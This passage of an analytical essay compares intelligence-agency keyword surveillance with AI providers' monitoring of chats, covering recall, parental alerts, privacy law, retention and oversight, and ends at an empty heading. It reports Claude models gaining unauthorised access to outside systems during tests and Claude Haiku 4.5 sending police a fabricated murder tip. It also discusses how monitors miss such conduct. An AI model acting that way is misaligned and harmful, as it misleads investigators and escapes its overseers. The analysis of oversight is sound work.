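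Some successes have no visible connection to word search. NSA's *Touchdown for SIGINT In East Pacific Drug Bust* (2006) credits the seizure of 2.7 tonnes of cocaine from a Mexican ship "exclusively" to signals intelligence. Signals intelligence includes decoded messages and radio bearings, so the seizure can't count as evidence for keyword spotting.

Like the Persian-language analysts, the Texas analyst with the drug-trafficking case already had a target. The record contains much less evidence that word search can find dangerous people whom analysts don't already know about.

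### Why speech searches miss calls

Callers often leave out the words an analyst expects, without meaning to hide anything. Two people who have already discussed a delivery can say that "it" will arrive on Thursday. A keyword list cannot usefully include "it", and a better speech recogniser would not help, because the sentence does not say what is being delivered.

Some sentences make sense only to people with the right background knowledge. In May 2011 Bob Woodward reported in The Washington Post on an intercepted call that had helped the CIA find Osama bin Laden. A friend asked bin Laden's courier where he had been, and the courier answered, "I'm back with the people I was with before." American intelligence was already monitoring the friend and knew the courier's history, so analysts understood that he had probably returned to al-Qaeda's inner circle. A search for terrorist vocabulary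 would have missed the sentence, and a linguist who knew nothing about the courier might have missed it too.

Monitoring also misses things because of language. Dan Kaufman, who ran DARPA's information research office, told The Intercept in 2015 that transcribing phone conversations was "super hard" because the lines were noisy and people spoke informally. News broadcasts were much easier, and by 2008 a government tool could transcribe and translate them in six languages. Phone calls in those languages could still be poorly covered. In 2011, the Texas director was still telling units in Afghanistan what the technology needed to become a "game-changing success".

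Poor coverage can mislead an agency about where the danger is. If its software works well in Spanish and badly in Pashto, it will find more threats in Spanish even if the two groups of callers are equally dangerous. Managers who assign linguists based on past finds may then widen the gap.

No search can find a call that the agency didn't collect or has deleted. Bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and he sent his messages by courier. Schneier's *MYSTIC* summarises a Washington Post report on an NSA programme that recorded every phone call in one country but kept the recordings for only a month. An analyst who learned a suspect's name on 1 June could not search the recordings for calls from April.

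Collected calls can be hard to find if the records attached to them are wrong. In December 2008, human sources gave the NSA new information about Mexico's Nextel phone network, which analysts used to locate their targets more precisely. According to an internal NSA account, the analysts then discovered that the collection system wasn't properly linking search terms to the network's cells. A search limited to one neighbourhood could therefore have missed a call made there, even if the speech was clear.

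### What AI providers report finding

OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports about what the user called "cyber special operations", including harassment of Chinese dissidents abroad. OpenAI's investigators matched some of the descriptions to real activity online and banned the account.

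The investigators had found a serious operation, but the user had made their work much easier by describing the operation in writing. One of the status reports suggested that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, so monitoring exposed the operation but may not have stopped it. As with the NSA's newsletters, a report of this kind doesn't show how many similar users the company missed.

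Anthropic has published more about the scale of a search, though the search covered records of its own testing and internal use rather than customers' chats. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

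The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe, a rate of one per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed.

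The result is reassuring about the number of serious incidents, but less so about recall. Anthropic already knew what the four cases looked like when it ran the larger search, so finding them again was a fairly easy test. The search could still have missed an incident of a different kind. The earlier miss happened because the transcripts were outside the search, so a better classifier would not have prevented it.

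### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October and published its account two days later.

In the test, Claude had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid sending forms. On a page with a tip form, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named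 on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

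The text of the tip was harmless by the standards of most moderation software. It contained no threats, abuse or mention of hacking, and Claude had been asked to do tasks like filling in forms. To see the problem, a monitor had to notice that the form belonged to a police force and that the writer could not have been a witness. A monitor checking the whole transcript only for signs of a break-in could have correctly found none and still missed the problem.

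Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the tip and similar incidents as minimal. That seems fair for this tip, but largely because of the spam filter. A detective who received it might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or treated it as support for a wrong theory. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

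### The test of ChatGPT's parental alerts

Outsiders can rarely test a provider's monitoring, because they don't see which conversations it flags. ChatGPT's alerts to parents are an exception, since a tester can control both a teenager's account and the linked parent's account and see whether an alert arrives.

Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses technology for families, published *ChatGPT for Teens* in October 2026. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent before starting to chat. They played four teenagers, one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one included explicit statements about the crisis, but no parent received an alert.

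The group also ran a longer set of prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode on 18 August. Child psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* adds the results of an earlier test, from November 2025.

| Test | What testers sent | Alerts to the parent | Delay |
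|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Explicit messages about suicide and self-harm | Some, but not in every case | 24 to more than 48 hours |
| July–August 2026, one account | 990 prompts, 541 calling for a crisis resource | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message |
| August–September 2026, one account | 450 prompts, 251 calling for a crisis resource | 2 | Within an hour of testing on those topics |
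| New accounts, 2026 | Conversations of up to an hour | 0 | No alert arrived |

OpenAI disputes the findings. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) explains that checking a parent's identity and linking the accounts can take several hours, and that OpenAI's commitment to send alerts in less than an hour applies only afterwards. The company argued that it had to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult.

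Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for more than three hours, the approximate delay OpenAI had given it, and had received no alerts. It doesn't say how many accounts, and missing alerts from ten fully linked accounts would be much stronger evidence of failure than missing alerts from two. OpenAI updated its help page about the delay only after the tests, so parents who relied on the alerts earlier may not have known about it.

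Two alerts for 450 prompts may make the system look worse than it was. The prompts covered many conditions, some of which the alerts may not cover, and a parent doesn't need 251 separate messages. OpenAI may have intended the system to send one alert about suicide and self-harm and another about disordered eating, both within the hour. However, neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and the system sent no reminder when the dangerous conversations continued.

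Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on weeks of history rather than on the severity of one conversation. The results fit that explanation, but the accounts with a long history had also had much more time to finish linking. A better test would be to link an account, use it for homework for two weeks and then introduce a crisis. If no alert came, the linking delay could not be the reason.

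If Common Sense Media is right, the design may be intended to reduce false alarms by waiting for a pattern, since a new account that immediately describes a crisis may belong to a tester or a prankster. Waiting would also delay help for a teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time. By comparison, the group found that some mental health apps designed for teenagers called a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

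Alerts also can't reach parents who haven't linked an account. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that his colleagues at Common Sense Media used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts with clues that the user was a teenager. Over a week, ChatGPT never moved the accounts to teen mode, even after testers repeatedly said they were 13. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports OpenAI's reply that its age estimate uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that some extra protections apply in the meantime.

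When no alert goes out, the teenager depends on ChatGPT's reply. According to Fowler, after teen mode launched, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of the cases that called for a crisis resource, down from 33%. OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed hotline information appearing more often for under-18s during the period. Both can be true, because the testers used fixed prompts while OpenAI's figures depend on what teenagers wrote.

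### Danger that builds up over many conversations

Some risks can be detected only by combining many messages. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to write an angry message about work. After one angry message, the chance that the writer is planning an attack is about one in 50,000. If ten messages each provided independent evidence of that strength, the odds would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance would be about 1%. With twenty such messages, it would be 91%.

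Real messages aren't independent. Someone with an unpleasant manager may complain twenty times without being any more dangerous than after the first complaint, so software that added up flags would classify many unhappy employees as threats. A change of subject, such as from complaints to weapons to a colleague's working hours, would be more informative than another complaint.

A provider can also flag dangerous messages and fail to act on them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the complaint's figures are right, the software repeatedly detected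 the danger, and the failure was in how the company responded to the accumulated flags.

Common Sense Media found in 2025 that ChatGPT became less safe during long conversations, and Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* notes that OpenAI has admitted this problem. The model's safeguards may therefore be least reliable when the evidence about a user is strongest.

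The pattern can also extend across accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for training their own models. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 each. A reviewer reading a single exchange might have seen only an ordinary programming question, so Anthropic had to look for coordination between accounts.

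### Fiction, jokes and real intent

A threatening sentence is more ambiguous in an AI chat than in a phone call. The people whose calls the NSA intercepted were mostly talking about their own lives, while people often use AI models to write stories, rehearse arguments and play characters. The teenagers in Common Sense Media's test were also fictional. A reviewer could have correctly dismissed their messages as role play, but dismissing the same words from a real girl would have been a disastrous mistake.

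Some people who write violent fiction are also dangerous. In 2005, a teacher at Virginia Tech reported her concerns about Seung-Hui Cho's behaviour and writing. He wrote violent plays for a class there in 2006, and in April 2007 he killed 32 people at the university. His teachers had met him and read his work, but they still couldn't know what he would do. Many students write violent fiction and never hurt anyone.

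Unlike an eavesdropper, an AI model can ask the user questions. Asking whether the user is safe, or what happens next in a story, may bring out information that no classifier could find in the original message. But the user can lie in reply, and people who deliberately disguise their purpose will lower the recall of any method that relies on their words.

### Models that no provider sees

A provider can monitor a conversation only if it passes through the provider's computers. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run privately. Unless the user installs monitoring software, nobody checks those conversations. The model may still refuse some requests, but people can retrain it to remove those refusals.

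Most people who use a private model have ordinary reasons. A hospital may want to keep patients' records on its own machines, and a lawyer may not want a client's secrets on another company's servers. Nobody has a reliable count of private conversations, or of how many are dangerous, so a provider's figures can't be used to estimate total AI misuse.

These figures can also mislead when compared over time. If a provider flags half as many violent conversations next year, its users may have become less violent, its classifier may have got worse, or the most worrying users may have moved to private models. If people who plan ahead are the most likely to move, the provider will mostly be left with people who act on impulse or don't realise anyone is watching, like the woman in Florida who used Claude as a diary.

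## Privacy, storage and oversight

The Florida woman who used Claude like a diary apparently didn't know that Anthropic's employees could read what she wrote. Software checks what nearly all other users write and finds nothing, so nobody ever reads it. People have argued for about twenty years over whether such a check by itself invades privacy.

### When only a machine listens

In December 2005, shortly after The New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international calls without warrants, the federal judge Richard Posner defended automated screening in The Washington Post. He wrote that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer isn't a sentient being, and that having computers sift the data first keeps intelligence officers from reading most of it.

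Kim Taipale, who runs a centre for technology policy, gave The Intercept a more cautious version of this argument. He said a system in which computers flag suspicious calls could be less invasive than one in which people listen, because people can misuse what they hear. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases over ten years in which staff deliberately misused surveillance tools, in several cases to spy on lovers or spouses. Taipale also wanted clear public rules and effective oversight for automated systems.

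His comparison works only if people would otherwise have listened to the same calls, and the agencies never had enough staff for that. David Medine of the US privacy board, who would discuss the technology only hypothetically, said it would let the government both process and listen to more calls.

In *Every Phone in America*, the economist David Friedman recalls a legal argument he once made as a "brief for the bad guys". Computers could transcribe every call and search the text for keywords. The government could claim that it needed no warrant until a human got involved, and that a keyword hit gave it grounds to obtain one.

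The second half of that argument is weak if the searches produce mostly false alarms. In the earlier worked example, fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 was dangerous, and only about one in 175,000 of the BND's matches in 2010 was relevant. American courts have never said what probability meets "probable cause", the standard for a warrant, but it is surely higher than either of these rates.

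Friedman asked his readers whether the government had used the first half. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, came fairly close with its 1982 rules, which treated electronic data as "collected" only once somebody had processed it into intelligible form. A machine transcript might have met that definition. In 2016 the department changed the rule, and information now counts as collected when an agency receives it.

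American courts have faced a similar question about email. In one case, Google's software matched four of a man's attachments to known images of child abuse and reported them without any employee opening them. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California ruled that this was an unlawful search, because the officer learned more from the images than from Google's report. Two other appeals courts had accepted similar searches. Like Posner, the California court gave great weight to whether a person had looked, but it concluded that the police needed a warrant before looking.

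Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that it makes no difference to privacy whether a human or a machine is listening. He argued that people care about consequences and would learn over time to fear computerised eavesdropping as much as human eavesdropping.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Someone who tells a chatbot about an affair may mainly fear that another person will read it, and a classifier for violence does not cause that harm. Someone who makes a tasteless joke about a bomb has reason to fear the software itself. Stanley's argument has also become stronger because AI companies' software can now end a chat or contribute to an account being paused before any employee reads the conversation.

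A 2014 experiment gives Taipale some support. Gale Lucas and her colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk to an animated interviewer about their health and feelings. Participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid of disclosing things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person controlled it. But nothing they said could get them into trouble, so the experiment doesn't test Stanley's claim.

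### What people stop saying

The best evidence that monitoring changes behaviour comes from the months after Snowden's leaks in June 2013. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. He chose the articles with a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising, but dropped by nearly 30% after the leaks and then kept falling.

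Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked at Google searches in 11 countries and asked people to rate how much trouble each search term might cause them. After the leaks, searches fell for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the US government. The drop was a few per cent, much smaller than the one Penney found. Neither study can fully separate the effect of fear from that of changes in the news, but the articles Penney studied did worse than comparison articles on other subjects, so a general decline in traffic is an unlikely explanation.

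In a PEN American Center survey of American writers later in 2013, 24% said they had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails because of surveillance. Writers who felt strongly about surveillance were probably more likely to answer. Still, the figure concerns private conversations, which are more like AI chats than reading an encyclopedia is.

Comparable measurements for AI users are hard to find. For a 2025 study, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues at Duke University interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that medical privacy law protected these conversations. People who think their words are confidential have little reason to hold back, so the effect of monitoring may grow as more users learn about it.

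Providers could measure whether fear of being reported keeps users from discussing suicide or violence by comparing how often these subjects came up before and after news of police referrals appeared. Even a small effect could matter. By the estimate given earlier, about 1.5 million people a week might show signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT. If fear of being reported stopped one in ten of them from mentioning it, 150,000 people a week would miss whatever help the model could have offered.

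### Intrusion in four stages

In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights settled the dispute over machine scanning, at least for governments in Europe, by ruling that the right to private life applies from the start of bulk interception, including to the automated part. Journalists and human rights groups had brought the case, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, to challenge Britain's bulk interception of communications after Snowden's disclosures. The court found that interception intrudes more on privacy at each stage. It considered collecting messages and discarding them immediately a fairly minor intrusion, and held that the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines what a particular person said.

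*UK’s Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) describes the court's four stages of bulk interception, and an AI provider's system has a rough equivalent of each.

| Stage in the judgment | With an AI provider | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Interception and first storage | The provider logs the chat | The user chose to send it to the provider |
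| Automated selection | Classifiers score the chat | They score everyone, usually without a named target |
| Examination by an analyst | A reviewer reads the chat | The provider can act without this stage |
| Later storage, use and sharing | The provider keeps the chat, bans the user or tells the police | The provider may also train models on chats |

The judges allowed bulk interception but required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body, which doesn't have to be a court, must approve the operation at the outset. The authorities must assess at each stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. An independent body must also supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards.

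The European Court of Human Rights regarded the choice of search terms as one of the most important points because it can let an agency single out a particular person. The court accepted that a warrant could not list every term, but said it must at least name the types of terms. A "strong selector", such as an email address, needs separate internal approval before it is used. Britain's system had no independent authorisation, its warrants left out the categories of terms, and analysts needed no prior approval for terms linked to individuals. The court unanimously found a violation, according to its *UK surveillance regime* (2021). By 12 votes to 5, it accepted the rules under which Britain requested intercepts from other countries.

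Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the majority because, on a graded scale, access to stored data no longer counts as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. If access is just a later point in one process, a government may find it easier to defend the whole process than to justify each time somebody opens a file.

For an AI provider, the closest equivalent of a strong selector is a user's account. A reviewer who opens a flagged user's earlier chats to look for a pattern is singling out that person, which a classifier scoring a billion people's messages doesn't do. By the court's reasoning, the review therefore needs more justification than the scan. A provider could require another employee's approval for the review and a record of the reason.

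### Where consent changes the analysis

The European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, and an AI provider can argue that its users agreed to its terms of service, whereas the people whose calls the NSA intercepted had not agreed to anything. Users who have read that staff may check flagged chats can decide what to type or choose another provider.

This argument is fair for people who know the terms, but few read them, and agreement to a long document is weak evidence of what users expect. EU data protection law requires consent to be specific and freely given. Providers therefore generally rely on their "legitimate interests" when they monitor for abuse, and must weigh those interests against the user's. This is in effect the same kind of judgment about proportionality that the Strasbourg court asked Britain to make.

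Users who accept the company's monitoring also don't thereby consent to a police search. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Google's terms, which warned users that Google might review their content, didn't remove a user's expectation of privacy against the government. But terms can weaken other protections. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, also in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities.

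A user can't consent on behalf of other people, such as a partner whose illness comes up in a chat or a caller who reaches an AI assistant. The provider can best protect those people by storing less of each conversation.

### Germany's court and its deadline

In October 2024 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court imposed stricter rules on the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which since 2015 has had the power to search international communications by keyword for signs of cyberattacks. According to the court's *The Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct strategic surveillance of international telecommunications* (2024), such searches are a particularly severe intrusion because the BND can use them against anyone, without any specific reason to suspect that person. The court still allowed them in principle because a cyberattack on water or power supplies could be as dangerous as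 an armed attack.

They found four defects in the law:

- It had no clear rules for removing purely domestic messages, which the BND inevitably picks up when it taps internet traffic.
- It did too little to stop the BND from using search terms that concern the most intimate part of life against people abroad.
- The BND had to delete its records of the surveillance too early.
- The members of the oversight commission did the work on the side, and the law didn't ensure that any of them had experience as a judge.

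The BND had to delete the records of what it had done at the end of the following calendar year, but it informed people only after the surveillance had permanently ended. By the time somebody learned of it and went to court, the evidence might be gone. The court therefore objected to deleting these records so soon, although privacy rulings usually demand earlier deletion. An AI provider creates the same problem if it deletes both a chat and the record of who opened it. It can delete the chat early and still keep a record of which employee opened it, when and why.

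The rule on intimate matters would be awkward for an AI company. The court protects people who express their innermost thoughts to someone they trust when they can reasonably expect that nobody else is listening. Many users confide in chatbots this way, though it's uncertain whether a chatbot would count as a trusted person. A classifier for suicidal thoughts searches for such confidences. Its purpose is to help the user, which makes a large difference, but the monitoring is much harder to justify if the provider also sends these chats to reviewers or the police.

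The court gave parliament until 31 December 2026 to fix the law. The Bundestag passed a reform on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). Besides the deadline, beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) lists Russian sabotage and Germany's dependence on tips from foreign agencies as reasons for the reform. Those tips had helped to prevent several planned terrorist attacks.

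The government's bill went well beyond repairing the four defects. Under the old law, the BND could examine the content of messages only as it collected them. According to Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, the draft of July 2026 let the BND keep the content for up to six months and search it for terms it discovered later. RHINEHART offered the NSA's analysts the same kind of retrospective search. *Germany’s Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm (2026)* describes this storage as a way to allow "cold-start" analysis, in which an agency begins with little or nothing on file about a suspect.

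In an interview, *Es reicht nicht aus nur Informationen zu beschaffen* (2026), Thorsten Frei, who then ran the Chancellery, defended the government's plan to keep data for six to twelve months. He argued that partner agencies had long done this, in some cases keeping data for much longer. Reporter ohne Grenzen objected that the BND could run new searches for half a year on messages that had aroused no suspicion when it collected them, which the organisation considered a serious risk for journalists' sources.

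The draft also replaced the 20% limit on intercepted capacity with a limit of 15% of the capacity of all telecommunications networks. Reporter ohne Grenzen applied the new figure to the internet exchange in Frankfurt, which can carry 200 terabits per second but whose traffic peaked at 19.64 over five years. Fifteen per cent of that capacity is 30 terabits per second, which is more than the peak. The old limit would have been 40, also above the peak, so it wasn't much of a restriction there either.

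The coalition amended the bill in its final week, so some details of the July draft may not have become law. *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* (Leisegang and Biselli, 2026) reports that the changes improved protection for people bound by professional secrecy and slightly strengthened oversight. Experts had called the bill unconstitutional, and Leisegang and Biselli expected it to end up before the same court. The earlier ruling required tighter limits on keyword searches, and the law that resulted fixes some defects but also gives the BND more material to search.

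### How long providers keep chats

Retrospective search requires an archive, and AI providers already have one because users like to return to their old chats. The table gives the main rules for consumer accounts from policies that three companies published in 2025. The companies change these policies often.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
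| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them; up to five years for training, if the user allows it | Up to 30 days | Up to two years, and up to seven for the classifiers' scores |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | 72 hours for temporary chats | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |

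Google's three-year retention period covers chats that people read to check and improve the product, while Anthropic's two-year period covers chats that break its rules, so the two aren't directly comparable. The NSA could generally keep phone calls for five years if it collected them under section 702, the American law on intercepting foreigners' communications with the help of American companies.

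Keeping flagged chats longer helps reviewers spot patterns, but most flags are wrong. If the provider in the worked example stored every flagged chat for two years, its single check, at 100,900 flags a day, would produce an archive of about 74 million chats, of which about 657,000 would be dangerous. The other 73 million would be harmless, and many of them would probably be more sensitive than average, since they resembled violence or despair closely enough for the classifier to flag them. A provider could avoid most of this extra storage by returning a chat to the ordinary deletion schedule once a reviewer dismisses the flag.

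Retained scores carry a different risk, because no one can check them once the company has deleted the chats. If an old classifier treated thriller writers as threats, a violence score of 0.9 from six years ago could still count against one of them.

### Court orders and police demands

A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times, which was suing the company over copyright, wanted evidence that users had obtained its articles from ChatGPT. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, but not those of large business customers. OpenAI could stop saving new data that September, but it had to keep what it had already stored.

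The court then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The people in that sample had done nothing to attract attention, but their words were in an archive that somebody found useful for another purpose.

Police demands usually concern one suspect, and American investigators normally need a warrant to see the content of messages. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known case of federal investigators using a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. A suspected administrator of child abuse sites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared two harmless prompts, one about Sherlock Holmes. Investigators eventually identified him from other details he had revealed.

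The warrant used words to find a person, as a keyword search does. Police have made much broader requests of this kind to Google. After a fire at a Denver house killed five people in 2020, detectives asked the company who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to three teenagers. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it didn't approve such warrants in general.

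An address that hardly anyone looks up is a precise search term, but a warrant for everyone who had asked a chatbot about hydrogen peroxide would return a huge number of people who wanted to bleach their hair or clean a cut. Jennifer Granick of Stanford worried in 2015 that the government might temporarily store and transcribe all American phone calls to search the text. AI providers already store their users' chats as text, so the government would only need a court's permission to search them.

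### What overseers are told

The privacy board's report on section 702 never mentioned speech recognition, and the courts may not have known much more. In a third article, The Intercept asked Robert Litt, the intelligence community's chief lawyer, whether anyone had told the secret surveillance court that the NSA transcribed calls. Litt replied that the court's orders specify which kinds of processing the government may use, and that it made no difference whether this meant speech recognition or "800 monkeys sitting at typewriters". But none of the published orders appeared to contain anything specific about processing.

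The court had reason to be suspicious. In 2011 its presiding judge, John Bates, complained that the government had misdescribed the scope of its collection for the third time in less than three years. The judges had believed that the NSA searched a small part of the internet traffic in one programme, when it was searching all of it. Judges who rely on the agency's description of its software can't easily discover what that description omits. Section 702 also requires analysts to delete certain information about Americans, but the privacy board found that they rarely did. President Trump dismissed three of the board's members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

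Germany has been much more open. Its yearly reports on search terms, matches and useful finds made the false-alarm calculations possible. The reform of its intelligence law puts a professional body, the Independent Control Council, in charge of supervising the intelligence services. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports the government's view that this will strengthen oversight. The reform may improve the inspections but still leave the public with less information.

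Reporter ohne Grenzen was doubtful about the oversight proposed in the July draft. The council's court-like branch would grow from six members to eight, but it would supervise all the federal intelligence services rather than only the BND. Nobody would represent the people under surveillance when an agency asked for permission. If an agency ignored an order from the council, the only consequence would be a report to parliament's control panel, which meets in secret. The council's first public report would cover 2028 to 2030 "in abstract form".

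AI companies' disclosures fall somewhere between those of the two countries. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, successful appeals, reports of child abuse material and government requests for data. OpenAI publishes similar figures on child safety and government requests, and has promised to publish more on violence. These counts don't include how many chats the software checked, how many it flagged or how many flags reviewers dismissed. Without those figures, readers can't calculate the precision of ChatGPT's monitoring for 2026, although they can calculate the BND's for 2010.

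The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. The Act was written with social media in mind, and it is debatable how much of it covers private chats with a model. A California law on companion chatbots requires operators to publish how they respond to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they refer someone to a crisis service. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children.

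California's count of referrals could easily mislead, because a company that shows a hotline number to everyone who mentions a bad day will report more referrals than one that correctly identifies people in danger. No regulator seems to require an estimate of recall. A company could get one by having reviewers read a random sample of chats that the software didn't flag. But at a base rate of one in 100,000, they would have to read about a million chats to find ten dangerous ones, which would be a major intrusion on privacy for a rough estimate. Suicidal thoughts are far more common, and a sample of 20,000 messages would contain about ten that express them.

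### Grouped summaries

Some designs let a provider learn from conversations without having people read each one. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude. A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. The software turns each summary into a list of numbers, groups summaries whose lists are close together, and has a model write a title and description for each group. It discards groups that come from too few users, and another model checks the rest for private information. An analyst sees only the groups, such as "writing thrillers that involve explosives".

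In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Their prompts looked harmless individually, and the pattern showed only when Clio grouped them. Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its classifiers, which had been flagging people who wanted help with their CVs.

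Clio can't find a lone attacker. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of a million contains about ten, probably spread over several groups, and Clio discards groups that are too small. Anthropic can loosen this privacy protection when it investigates abuse, and can let authorised staff trace a suspicious group back to accounts. In February 2025 it described a system for monitoring models that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, and a reviewer can open the cases that look harmful. This system can catch one person, but it lacks much of Clio's privacy protection.

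This trade-off is a mathematical one. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, adds a formal guarantee called differential privacy to the same kind of analysis. Leaving out a small extra term, the guarantee is that for any result the system might produce:

probability of the result with your conversation ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can infer about whether a particular conversation was in the data. Suppose the result is an alarm and the conversation is the only dangerous one. The formula then limits the system's chance of detecting it to *e*^ε times its chance of raising a false alarm. With ε = 1, a system that gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time can detect the threat at most 0.27% of the time. The classifier in the worked example flagged 90% of dangerous conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, a ratio of 900. To allow that ratio, ε would have to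 be at least 6.8, so a system that accurate could guarantee individuals only weak privacy.

### Detection on the user's own device

Google's scam detection for phone calls runs entirely on the user's phone. A small model checks the call as it happens for patterns typical of fraud, such as a caller claiming to work for a bank and urgently requesting a transfer. If it finds one, the phone warns the user. Google says the phone doesn't keep the audio or a transcript, or send either to the company. The feature is off by default, skips calls from the user's contacts, and beeps so that the other person knows it is running.

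This is the same task as earlier keyword spotting, but here the monitoring protects the person whose phone is monitored. A false alarm causes the user a moment of doubt, and no stranger hears the call. It works because the user wants the warning. A person planning an attack would turn the feature off, and a warning shown only to him would give him no new information. A single phone also can't detect that the same caller has tried 500 other people that morning.

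The design is very different if the phone reports what it finds. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Apple could have viewed the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. Security researchers objected that a government could make Apple add other images to the list, and that users had no way to check what was on it. The worry had some basis, since the BND had accepted search terms it couldn't explain. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. It kept a separate feature that detects nudity in children's messages and warns the child without telling Apple.

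### Chats the provider can't read

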